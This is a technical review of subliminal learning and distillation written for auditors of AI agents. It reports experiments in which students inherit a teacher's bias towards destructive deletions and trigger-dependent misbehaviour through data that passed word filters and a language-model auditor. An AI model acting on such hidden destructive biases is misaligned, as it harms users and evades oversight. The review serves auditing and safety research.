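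Real students train for many steps, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the argument still helps to explain what they learn. The teacher is a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student starts from the same weights and learns to match only those three outputs, on images of pure noise. After this training, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

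On 78% of training steps, the update that matched the three extra outputs also pointed towards better digit recognition, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so each step's effect on recognition was tiny. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of every update that the two directions shared, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this small network, at least, the mechanism in the theorem seems to cause most of the transfer.

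Ordinary outputs can pass on much less than these extra ones. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same clean network and learned to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard type for images, passed on practically none of the confusion. A very small network of a simpler type passed on about 40%, and wider versions passed on less. So a student that starts from the same network as its teacher won't necessarily pick up a fault in one task by copying the teacher on another.

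### Where the effect breaks down

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why some traits fail to transfer. They found that instructing the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Reversing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. For four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, adding the teacher's vector directly did not produce the preference, and the students did not acquire it either.

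Transfer also depended on the training procedure. Blank and colleagues saw none when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on with the common method LoRA. Plain gradient descent also failed to transfer the trait, although another group has reported success with it after tuning. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

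Evidence conflicts on whether traits still transfer when the training data is reworded. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the signal carrying the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) instead trained student models on a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not significantly.

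The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between unrelated models, and Cloud and colleagues found none when the base models differed. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this with a teacher they had trained to count letters. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the accuracy of a student built on the same base model from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, no better than its control.

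Ordinary prose may pass on a trait it does not show, even to a model from a different family. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for a business objective. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained student models from several families on one version's answers or the other's. IBM's Granite avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios after training on the more cautious version's answers, but in only 28.1% after training on the other's.

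About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of this difference. At these tokens, the two teachers would have continued the same text differently, often with an everyday word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training cut Granite's gap from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5. With teachers from the Mistral family, the effect was weaker and less consistent. Using a different base model therefore does not always prevent transfer, though it usually blocks the number-sequence effect.

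### A teacher that prefers to delete

The most relevant experiment for an auditor of agents is by Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They fine-tuned a teacher model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with a spam account. This gave the teacher a strong bias towards destructive actions.

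The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or preparing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "clean". The prompt still listed the destructive tools as available, but no remaining plan used them. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on these plans and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

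The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it. Looking up information did not count as a choice. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rates for the three seeds were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average does not reliably predict how a single student will behave.

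In this test the agent only writes a plan. Dang and colleagues also built an environment that executes each tool call and returns the result, for up to eight turns. There, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

Larger models also showed the effect. When teacher and student both came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate in the planning test rose from 6.6% before training to 22.8% after. When a Llama teacher trained three smaller Qwen students, the average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one student's rate was only 3.6%.

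Dang and colleagues found mixed results for a second trait. They trained teachers to choose `chmod`, a command that changes file permissions, first when other commands would also work. The student's rate of doing this rose above its baseline in four of five pairings of models, but the test used only 20 tasks and an earlier, less thorough procedure.

The weakest evidence comes from TerminalBench, a benchmark of realistic command-line tasks. The teacher preferred a setting that gives every user full access to a file, and Dang and colleagues replaced each instance with a stricter setting before training the student. The student chose the unsafe setting first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, and the original model never did. They ran this evaluation with one seed and do not base their claim on it.

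### Separating the bias from the style

Fine-tuning changed the teacher's writing style as well as its preferences. Its plans were about 9 to 14 words long and usually named a single tool, while the original model wrote about 65 words and called three or four. A student that learns the terse style immediately commits to one action, which is sometimes destructive.

Dang and colleagues used two kinds of control. In one, the student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. In the other, the format-matched control, the student learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the biased teacher, in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

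| Student | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, tools executed | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Style probably explains part of the planning result, because even the students of harmless teachers had higher rates than the original model. When the agent could investigate before acting, both controls chose destructive actions first about as rarely as the original model did, but the biased teacher's students remained 20 points above the format-matched control. This is the best evidence that those students acquired the bias itself.

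The teacher in the format-matched control was trained on reversible actions and learned to prefer them, which complicates the comparison. On tasks that required deletion, its students chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. That preference could have lowered the control's figure of 6.9%, which would then understate the effect of style. Against the random-task control, the gap in the planning test is 19 points rather than 29.

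The controls also weaken the evidence for transfer from Llama to Qwen. The Qwen student's increase was 9.3 points, less than the 15.2 points that a Llama student gained from a teacher with no deletion bias. There was no matched control for Qwen, so the result may reflect style alone.

### What the filter may leave behind

To check whether their word filter had missed anything, Dang and colleagues asked a second language model to flag any plan that hinted at destruction. It caught all five test plans that hinted at it without using a filtered word. In the filtered data it found only one more plan to remove, and the students trained afterwards averaged 41.8%, no lower than before.

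The remaining plans did not favour drastic actions either. Their visible choices were milder than those of the format-matched teacher, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

The signal may instead lie in which plans are missing. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teachers' plans for the three seeds, but almost none of the control teachers'. Of the 60 original prompts, 22, 52 and 38 remained. For example, a request to check old session data could disappear from the training set because the teacher proposed purging the data. The student would then see fewer examples of handling such data safely, even though no single plan in the training set would look wrong.

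The student's destructive rate was highest where the filter removed the most plans and lowest where it removed the fewest. This may be because the most strongly biased teachers both lose more plans to the filter and pass on more of their bias. Greater removal went with a higher student rate in eight of ten conditions, which chance could explain. The effect also persisted in the larger models, where the filter kept most of the data, so it does not require heavy selection. Dang and colleagues did not identify what carries the bias.

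However, selection alone can have such effects. Blank and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who gave a student model a new bias just by choosing which subset of a dataset to train it on. An auditor who receives a filtered dataset should therefore ask what the filter removed and from which prompts.

### Traits that depend on a trigger

Dang and colleagues trained teachers to misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, which is the closest parallel to a misaligned cue in these experiments. For the three seeds, the teachers' destructive rates were 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% with the phrase and 6.0%, 11.6% and 7.4% without it. The phrase changed their students' rates by at most one percentage point.

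These teachers acted destructively in only half their training examples, so the bias may have been too weak to pass on. But Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* with teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text hardly ever refused these requests, whereas students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities often did.

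Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a general trait changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a conditional one may leave them unchanged when the trigger is absent. Full probabilities help because they show changes that rarely appear in text. Suppose a teacher raises the probability of some word at one point in an answer from 0.1% to 0.2%. A thousand sampled answers would contain about one extra instance, which could easily be random variation. If the student receives the probabilities, a single answer is enough to show the difference.

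Dubiński and colleagues transferred a conditional trait through number sequences. Their teacher models answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and for none with men's names. A student trained only on the sampled numbers partly learned the rule, peaking at 17.0% and ending at 8.5%, but it needed a dataset 50 times larger.

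Dang and colleagues' null result therefore shows that a student trained on a few hundred plans can easily lack a trait its teacher has, but not that conditional traits cannot transfer.

### Comparing ways to train the student

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They gave each teacher a narrow fault, such as harmful medical advice, and started the student from the original, aligned model. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns from the teacher's sampled answers. In offline distillation, it matches the teacher's full probabilities on those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token.

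The training prompts were harmless, and for the first two methods another model removed any misaligned answers. The table gives the share of the Llama students' answers that were misaligned in later tests. The original model's share was 6.7%, and the teachers' averaged 83.3%.

| Training method | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
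| Offline distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With everyday prompts, both on-policy and offline distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning did, and on-policy distillation passed on nearly as much as offline. Maths problems passed on much less, although there were about six times as many of them. Some of the effect on everyday prompts may come from subtly bad advice that the filter missed, but maths answers are unlikely to contain such advice. Askin and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each method and reported the best run, so the table does not show how much misalignment an ordinary training run would transfer.

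Filtering did not stop on-policy transfer. When Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers from the student's own writing before each update, 80–85% of the answers remained and the student became just as misaligned. Tang and Yen also found that a teacher's scores alone could shift a student from another model family. The student, Granite, avoided the harmful option in 42.5% of scenarios after the cautious teacher did the scoring and 33.4% after the other teacher did.

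Askin and colleagues also used distillation to vary the teacher separately from the model that wrote the training text. In one comparison, a student whose teacher had a fault in medical tutoring gave misaligned answers in 52.8% of tests when the teacher had written the text, and in 51.7% when a model with a fault in sports summaries had written it. With the sports model as the teacher, the figures were 16.4% for its own text and 12.8% for the medical model's. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines where the misalignment appears, while the data control how much of it passes to the student.

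An aligned teacher also brought misaligned students close to the original model's behaviour under all three methods. If a developer distils a student from a faulty agent and later from a sound one, the student may lose the fault, but the faulty agent will still have it.

### What an auditor can conclude

Inspecting the training data cannot show that a student model is free of its teacher's traits. Dang and colleagues' plans passed both a word filter and a language-model auditor, and in on-policy distillation the student's training text contains nothing the teacher wrote. An auditor has to test how the student behaves. The choice of tests matters because the biased teacher's students nearly always complied when instructions forbade destruction, but showed the bias when the instructions left the choice open.

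The gap between the student and the original model also depended on the number of harmless alternatives. When an ambiguous task offered only one, the original model chose the destructive option first 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%.

A student's lack of a fault is weak evidence that its teacher lacks it too. One of Dang and colleagues' three main students inherited far less of the bias than the other two, which is a reason to test several seeds. More seeds would not have revealed the teachers' dependence on the trigger, because none of the three students inherited it. The risk of missing a fault is probably greatest when the student comes from a different base model, learned only from sampled text, or learned from a teacher whose fault appears only in rare conditions. All three are likely when an outsider uses an agent's records to clone it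 and the agent itself is kept secret.

If the student misbehaves, the auditor still needs a comparison before blaming the teacher. The random-task control chose destructive actions first in 16.4% of planning trials, although nobody had trained its teacher to prefer them. To see how much of the behaviour comes from the training itself, the auditor can train a second student in the same way on a sound teacher's answers in the same format. Even then, the auditor should run the same ambiguous tasks on the original teacher if possible, and Dang and colleagues recommend testing both models.

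## Questioning the teacher on new states

An auditor who can run the original teacher can query it interactively to see what it does in states missing from its recordings. Researchers mostly use such queries to train better students, so they take the states from the student's own runs. Those states help expose cues the student has added. A misaligned cue in the teacher is harder to find this way, because the auditor may have to construct states that neither the teacher nor the student would reach on its own.

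### Two rounds of DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the best-known way to train a student with queries. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Record the teacher for some episodes and train a first student on the recordings.
2. Let the student act, and save the states it visits.
3. Query the teacher in each of those states.
4. Add the new states and actions to all the earlier ones, and train a new student on the combined data.
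5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the student that does best in validation.

The teacher can also take some of the actions in step 2, because a poor early student may reach states that later students never will. Ross and colleagues report that leaving the student in full control after the first round often works best.

The car that brakes for 50 steps at a red light and then drives for 50 shows what the loop achieves. Suppose training can produce only two students. One repeats the previous action, and the other follows the light but misreads it in 3% of images. The table shows how many of the teacher's actions each would predict correctly.

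| States in the training data | Repeats the previous action | Follows the light |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 100 states from the teacher's run | 99 | 97 |
| Round 2: 100 states from the student's run | 50 | 97 |
| Both rounds together | 149 | 194 |

After round 1, training selects the student that repeats the previous action, because it fits the recordings slightly better. That student never stops braking. Its run therefore adds 50 states in which the light is green, the previous action was braking and the teacher would drive. The teacher's own run contains only one such state, when the light changes. With the combined data, training selects the student that follows the light.

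### What queries add to recordings

DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the teacher could recover from a student's mistake. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the largest loss of return that a single wrong action can cause in any state if the teacher takes over from the next step. A car that brakes for one step too long loses about one step's reward, while a car that drives off a bridge loses everything it could still have earned.

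Ross and colleagues use the same quantity in a short proof. Suppose the student acts for the first part of an episode and the teacher takes over for the rest. Letting the student act for one step longer matters only if its action at that step differs from the teacher's, and then it costs at most μ. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end, one step at a time, gives

extra cost ≤ μHe

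where H is the number of steps and e is the student's error rate in the states it visits itself. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and μ = 1, the student loses at most 0.1 steps' reward. The quadratic bound for ordinary cloning, which uses the error rate in the teacher's states, allows a loss of 10 steps.

DAgger keeps e low by training on the student's own states. For a deterministic teacher and n episodes of queries, Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall in return is at most of order μH log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. The next table compares this with two bounds for cloning, assuming 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 each, a million possible policies and 3,400 episodes. It leaves out constant factors, so only large differences between the bounds are meaningful.

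| Method | Order of the bound | Shortfall if μ = 1 | Shortfall if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions | H² log\|Π\|/n | 41 | 41 |
| DAgger | μH log\|Π\|/n | 0.41 | 41 |
| Cloning with log loss | H log\|Π\|/n | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Cloning with log loss matches DAgger's best case without any queries, even when a single mistake loses a lot of reward, so queries seem very valuable only in comparison with the first row. Foster and colleagues prove that, under realizability, no method with queries can do better for every set of policies. Their proof uses a task with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where μ is 1 and every method still loses on the order of H/n.

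A simple task of this type shows why queries may not help. Each episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/n, and otherwise in a common one, and stays there throughout. The two candidate policies act differently only in the rare state. After n episodes, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never visited the rare state. It would then be unable to distinguish the two policies, however many queries it had made in the common state.

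The theorem assumes that the learner can reach a state only by starting an episode in the usual way and acting. But an auditor may be able to place the teacher directly in the rare state, where one query is enough to determine which policy it follows.

Foster and colleagues describe one exception to their result, which applies when the student has a separate rule for every step of the episode. DAgger's bound then depends on μ, while the bound for cloning depends on the largest possible return, so queries help when mistakes reduce the return only slightly. Few neural networks have separate rules for each step. Foster and colleagues also acknowledge that queries probably help in practice, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions leave out. Two papers from 2026 each drop one of these assumptions.

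### Teachers that make random mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a noisy teacher. At each step, the teacher follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action from a second policy, which represents the noise. The student has to match the clean policy but observes only the noisy teacher.

The number of episodes this takes from recordings alone grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᴴ⁺² in the worst case. For 100-step episodes, 5% noise multiplies the number by about 190, and 20% noise multiplies it by almost 8 billion. The number grows so quickly because an early slip can lead the teacher away from the states the clean policy would have reached. With 5% noise, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no slip, so there is very little evidence about the clean policy's later steps.

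With queries, the student can visit those later states itself. Even at step 100, the teacher follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η. Sriraman and colleagues give a method whose number of episodes grows only as H²/(1 − η)², but it requires knowing how much noise there is and what form it takes. A second method does not require this knowledge, and its guarantee does not depend on the horizon. It works if the clean policy is deterministic and the noise is not too frequent and does not favour particular actions too strongly.

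Their experiments agree with the theory when the noise is strong. In one experiment, a small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate result. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and after the first error it wrote only random tokens. Cloning learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million interactions, and standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing. The researchers' own version of on-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that its student always chooses the most probable token, while the student in the standard version samples at random. When the teacher had no noise, ordinary cloning learned fastest.

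An auditor should be clear about which of the two policies to copy. The noise in this model can depend on the state, so the model could describe a teacher that follows a misaligned cue 5% of the time. The methods of Sriraman and colleagues are meant to remove that behaviour, but an audit needs to keep it. The exponential increase does not apply to copying the teacher with its slips, and the log-loss guarantee still covers that task if the student can represent the noisy policy.

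### Students too small to copy the teacher

Viano and colleagues drop the assumption of realizability. Their student only needs to be able to represent the teacher's value function, not its policy. The value function gives the expected return after each possible action if the teacher acts from then on, and it can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a teacher might choose between equally good actions in some complicated pattern, which the value function doesn't have to capture because the actions have the same value.

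Their method, OVI, learns the policy for one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policy learned so far to reach that step and queries the teacher in the states it reaches. It then searches a class of value functions for the one that most favours the teacher's actions over the student's, and shifts the student towards the actions to which this function assigns high values. After many repetitions, no value function in the class favours the teacher's actions by much. The class includes the teacher's true value function, so the student's return must be close to the teacher's.

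This approach fails without queries. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method that uses recordings alone needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. OVI succeeds in the same tasks with a single query in a state that the teacher never visits.

They also tested OVI on four standard control tasks. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the students had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger worked well at 64 units but got worse as the student shrank, while OVI performed well even with 2 units per layer. OVI has a theoretical guarantee, but the number of queries it requires grows with the fifth power of the horizon.

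OVI can match the teacher's return without making the student behave more like the teacher, which is a serious drawback for an audit. In a synthetic task, Viano and colleagues measured how far the student's episodes differed from the teacher's by total variation distance. DAgger slowly reduced this distance. OVI matched the teacher's return much sooner, but the distance stayed the same throughout training.

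Suppose two corridors lead to a goal in the same number of steps, and the teacher always takes the left one. A value-based student may always take the right one and still get a perfect score. An auditor who used that student to find out which corridor the teacher takes would get the wrong answer. DAgger may produce a worse agent when the student is small, but it at least trains the student to match the teacher's actions.

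### Querying where candidate policies disagree

DAgger queries the teacher in every state the student visits, including many where the answer is already clear. De Haan and colleagues proposed targeted intervention, which uses fewer queries to find the features on which the teacher's actions depend.

The method starts with a list of features that might influence the teacher. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so training a separate policy for each soon becomes impractical. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network on the recordings, hiding a random subset of the features each time and adding an input that marks which ones are hidden. The trained network can then act as the policy for any subset.

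Next, they run a mixture of these policies and save the states it visits. In each state, they measure disagreement among the policies for different subsets as the average KL divergence between each policy and the mixture. They query the teacher only in the states with the most disagreement. Finally, they score subsets by how well their policies predict the teacher's answers, and keep the best.

The brake-light example has two features and four subsets. The table shows what each policy might do in two states that rarely appear in the recordings.

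| Features the policy can see | Light on, road clear | Light off, pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drive | Drive |
| Brake light | Brake | Drive |
| Pedestrian | Drive | Brake |
| Both | Unclear from the recordings | Unclear from the recordings |
| Teacher's answer | Drive | Brake |

Two queries are enough to reject the policy that uses only the light. They also show that a policy given both features is unreliable unless it happens to ignore the light.

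With more features, even scoring all the subsets takes too long, since thirty features give over a billion subsets. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to a subset's score, so they only have to estimate one weight per feature. This assumption can fail if two features are useful only in combination.

They tested the method on the tasks where they had deliberately shown students the teacher's previous action. On MountainCar and Hopper, it needed only a few queries to correctly identify the features that influenced the teacher. The resulting students did better than DAgger's with the same number of queries, but did not fully match students that had never seen the previous action. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper.

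The features must be separate for this to work. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs, so that each contained a little of every feature, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. Images raise the same problem, because a pixel can belong to the ball at one moment and the background at the next. For the Atari games, the researchers first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping each number would capture one feature.

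Querying the teacher did not work on these games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the teacher is an imperfect guide to reward. That explanation is less worrying for an auditor, who wants agreement, than for an engineer, who wants a good player. But the experiments also do not show that the queries found the right features, so there is no evidence that the method can identify a teacher's cues from images.

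A second version of the method did work on Atari. It lets the policy for each subset of features play, without querying the teacher, and keeps the subset that scores highest. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting student did as well as one that had never seen the previous action. But this method selects the features most useful for scoring, and a teacher with a misaligned cue may be using others.

### Constructing conflict states

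In the brake-light example, the student creates the informative states itself. It brakes by mistake, the light comes on with the road clear, and the teacher's answer shows that the light is not a reason to brake. More generally, a cue that the student has added from its own actions, such as its speed or its previous action, will tend to stop matching the teacher's reasons once the student is in control. DAgger and targeted intervention both use this.

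If the teacher itself relies on a cue, the student may never reach a state where that cue and the intended feature differ. Suppose the teacher at the red light ignores the light and drives when the car in front starts to move. If the car in front always obeys the light, a student that follows the light will agree with the teacher in every state that either visits. Further rounds of DAgger won't distinguish the two rules, because the student cannot make the car in front run a red light.

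Targeted intervention has the same limitation, because it searches for disagreement between the candidate policies only in states that those policies reach. In CoinRun's original levels, a policy that uses the coin and one that uses the end of the level would both run right, so the method would find no disagreement to query the teacher about.

An auditor who suspects a particular cue can construct the missing states by moving the coin, or by showing the teacher a red light and a moving car. The same measure of disagreement can then help the auditor choose among them. The auditor needs a suspicion to start from, and reading a student can help to form one, as it did in Pong.

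An auditor who has conflict states needs few queries. Suppose the teacher follows one of two cues, and 90% of the time takes the action that cue indicates. Each answer that matches the first cue favours it by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1 if the answers are independent. The auditor should vary the rest of the scene between queries, because the teacher may be using a third feature that all three states share.

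If the teacher has a memory, a single observation may not be enough to test it. The agent in the coloured-signal maze acts on a signal that it saw only at the start. To test whether the agent remembers the signal or relies on its location, the auditor has to show it the green signal first and then move the agent to the lower path, because an agent placed there directly would have no signal to remember.

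Sometimes an auditor can choose how an episode begins but cannot query the teacher at later points. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) work within this limit in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They vary the starting state, record what the teacher does, and look for statistical dependence. If no part of the starting state affects both a feature of the observation and the teacher's later actions, they hide that feature from the student.

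Questioning the teacher on new states can reveal a misaligned cue. If an auditor places CoinRun's coin at random and the teacher's moves do not depend on where it is, the teacher is not using the coin. But Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the teacher responds only to features that come from the underlying state of the system, and so is not misled by irrelevant details of the observation. An auditor cannot assume that. If the teacher responds to a lamp that flickers independently of everything else, their method will hide the lamp from the student, and the student will not learn to respond to it.

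### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The teacher scores text that the student wrote, so every token is a query in a state that the student reached. In a common version, the training signal for a token compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

a = log(p_teacher / p_student)

Training makes the token more likely if a is positive and less likely if a is negative. Developers have used on-policy distillation to train several recent models with public weights, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

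Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found that the student can reduce its measured difference from the teacher by repeating itself. They trained Qwen3 models on maths problems and tracked the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. The share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. In one answer, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

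When a sentence has just appeared several times in a language model's context, the model predicts that it will appear again. In a controlled test, Yu and colleagues varied the number of repetitions and compared the student's and teacher's predictions for the tokens that followed. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. When the researchers gave the teacher the beginning of a loop that a student had written, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. A low divergence on the student's own text can therefore mean that both models are predicting the same repetition.

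Yu and colleagues also point out that the student receives a signal only for tokens it writes, so it rarely learns about tokens that the teacher prefers but the student almost never chooses. Among the tokens with the largest gap between teacher and student, the student's median probability was about 0.0002. A token with that probability at a given point would have only a 0.08% chance of appearing there in at least one of four sampled answers.

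If a teacher's misaligned act begins with such a token, on-policy distillation may never teach it to the student. Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the student directly on the teacher's most probable tokens. Combined with a limit on the largest negative signals, this raised accuracy for one pair of models from about 7% to 20%.

### When the student learns what the teacher rates highly

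*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can learn its teacher's preferences accurately and still behave unlike it. The paper interprets the teacher's probabilities as a reward for the student's text. In one experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table shows how the models answered competition maths problems.

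| Model | Correct answers | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The problem was present in the teacher's ratings before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average signal, overlong and repetitive answers ranked highest. Training then made such answers more common, even though the training loss fell smoothly, as it does in a successful run.

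This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that teachers continue loops, because a teacher that is very unlikely to start a loop can still be very likely to continue one. When the teacher writes on its own, it seldom enters a loop, so this tendency seldom matters. An auditor who saw only this student would conclude that the teacher rambles and repeats itself, although the teacher finishes almost all its own answers within the limit. The auditor's conclusion would be true only of how the teacher continues or rates other models' text.

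Other pairs of models gave much better results. In one pair, the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that developers had trained by reinforcement learning from the same model as the student. The student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, without severe repetition. Still, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained student could solve and the original student could not, given enough attempts. This suggests that on-policy distillation mostly changes how often a student produces its existing behaviours. If the original student never produces the teacher's misaligned act, the training may have nothing to strengthen.

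In the failed run, leaving out answers that reached the length limit raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Training the student on ordinary examples first also helped, because the student then wrote fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward.

### Misleading and spurious signals

A more capable teacher does not necessarily give a better signal. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compares teachers' signals with whether the student's answers were correct. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the signal disagreed with the correctness of the answer in 30.6% of cases for a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% for a 30-billion one and 50.6% for a 235-billion one. Some disagreement may be harmless, since a correct answer can contain a bad step. The paper attributes the increase to a growing mismatch between the models, with larger teachers less likely to write text like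 the student's.

In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) filter out whole answers for which the teacher's average signal has the wrong sign. They keep a correct answer only if the teacher assigns it at least as high a probability as the student does, and an incorrect answer only if the teacher assigns it no higher a probability than the student does. On seven maths benchmarks, this raised the average score from 40.7 to 45.9 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3 to 49.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

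The signal can also be spurious in the sense that it has little to do with the question. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, point out that a teacher may favour a token because it fits a familiar phrase or answer format. To detect this, they calculate the signal for each token twice, once with the prompt and once without it, keeping the student's text up to that point the same:

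gap = |a(with prompt) − a(without prompt)|

If the gap is small, the signal probably reflects a general habit. Jiang and colleagues remove a token from training only if its gap is small and its signal is large, because weak signals do little damage. Average scores rose from 50.5 to 54.0 on visual understanding tests and from 60.4 to 63.5 on visual reasoning tests.

Both filters improve the student by discarding some of the teacher's questionable preferences. An auditor would want to examine those same preferences, so the discarded answers and tokens are worth keeping as a list of cases on which to query the teacher.

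An auditor could also test the teacher by comparing its own probabilities with and without the prompt. The gap is the wrong measure for this because it also depends on the student. If removing the prompt lowers the teacher's probability for a token from 0.8 to 0.08 and the student's from 0.4 to 0.04, the ratio between them does not change, so the gap is zero even though both models depend heavily on the prompt. The auditor should also change one part of the prompt at a time, since removing all of it cannot show which feature the teacher was using.

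## Testing a student before auditing it in the teacher's place

A student that matches its teacher on recorded states may still rely on different cues, so an auditor should test it before using it as a stand-in. The test has six steps:

1. State the claim about the teacher that the audit of the student should support.
2. List the cues that could explain the teacher's actions.
3. Build conflict states by changing one feature at a time.
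4. Measure how often student and teacher agree in states the teacher visits, states the student visits and altered states.
5. Repeat the measurements with students trained from other seeds, and with a control student that did not learn from this teacher.
6. Check any finding about the student on the teacher itself.

An auditor who has only recordings of the teacher cannot complete the fourth step or carry out the sixth, which limits the claims the audit can support.

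### Stating the claim

The student has to match the teacher in the states that the auditor's claim covers. An auditor who claims that a CoinRun agent ignores the coin in ordinary levels needs a student that matches the teacher in those levels. If the claim is that the agent would ignore the coin wherever someone put it, the student has to match the teacher in levels where the coin has been moved.

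Developers often leave this step out. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticises the habit of treating a student's score on one main test as evidence that it has kept the teacher's other capabilities. Wang measures what a student loses as an average difference from the teacher:

Δ = average over x in D of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

T is the teacher, S is the student, and D is a set of inputs that stress the capability being tested. φ is something the tester can observe about each model, and d measures how much the two observations differ. For an audit of one cue, D can be a set of conflict states and φ the chosen action, with d equal to 0 if the actions match and 1 if they don't. Δ is then one minus the intervention agreement.

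Wang proposes that papers on distillation include a short "Distillation Loss Statement". It would list the student's intended use, the main score, other important capabilities, the stress tests, the losses found, the losses not measured and the reasons for accepting them. An auditor can use the same form with one change. Wang lets developers call a difference corrective if the student has dropped an undesirable behaviour of the teacher, but in an audit that difference is the most serious loss because it hides the teacher's fault.

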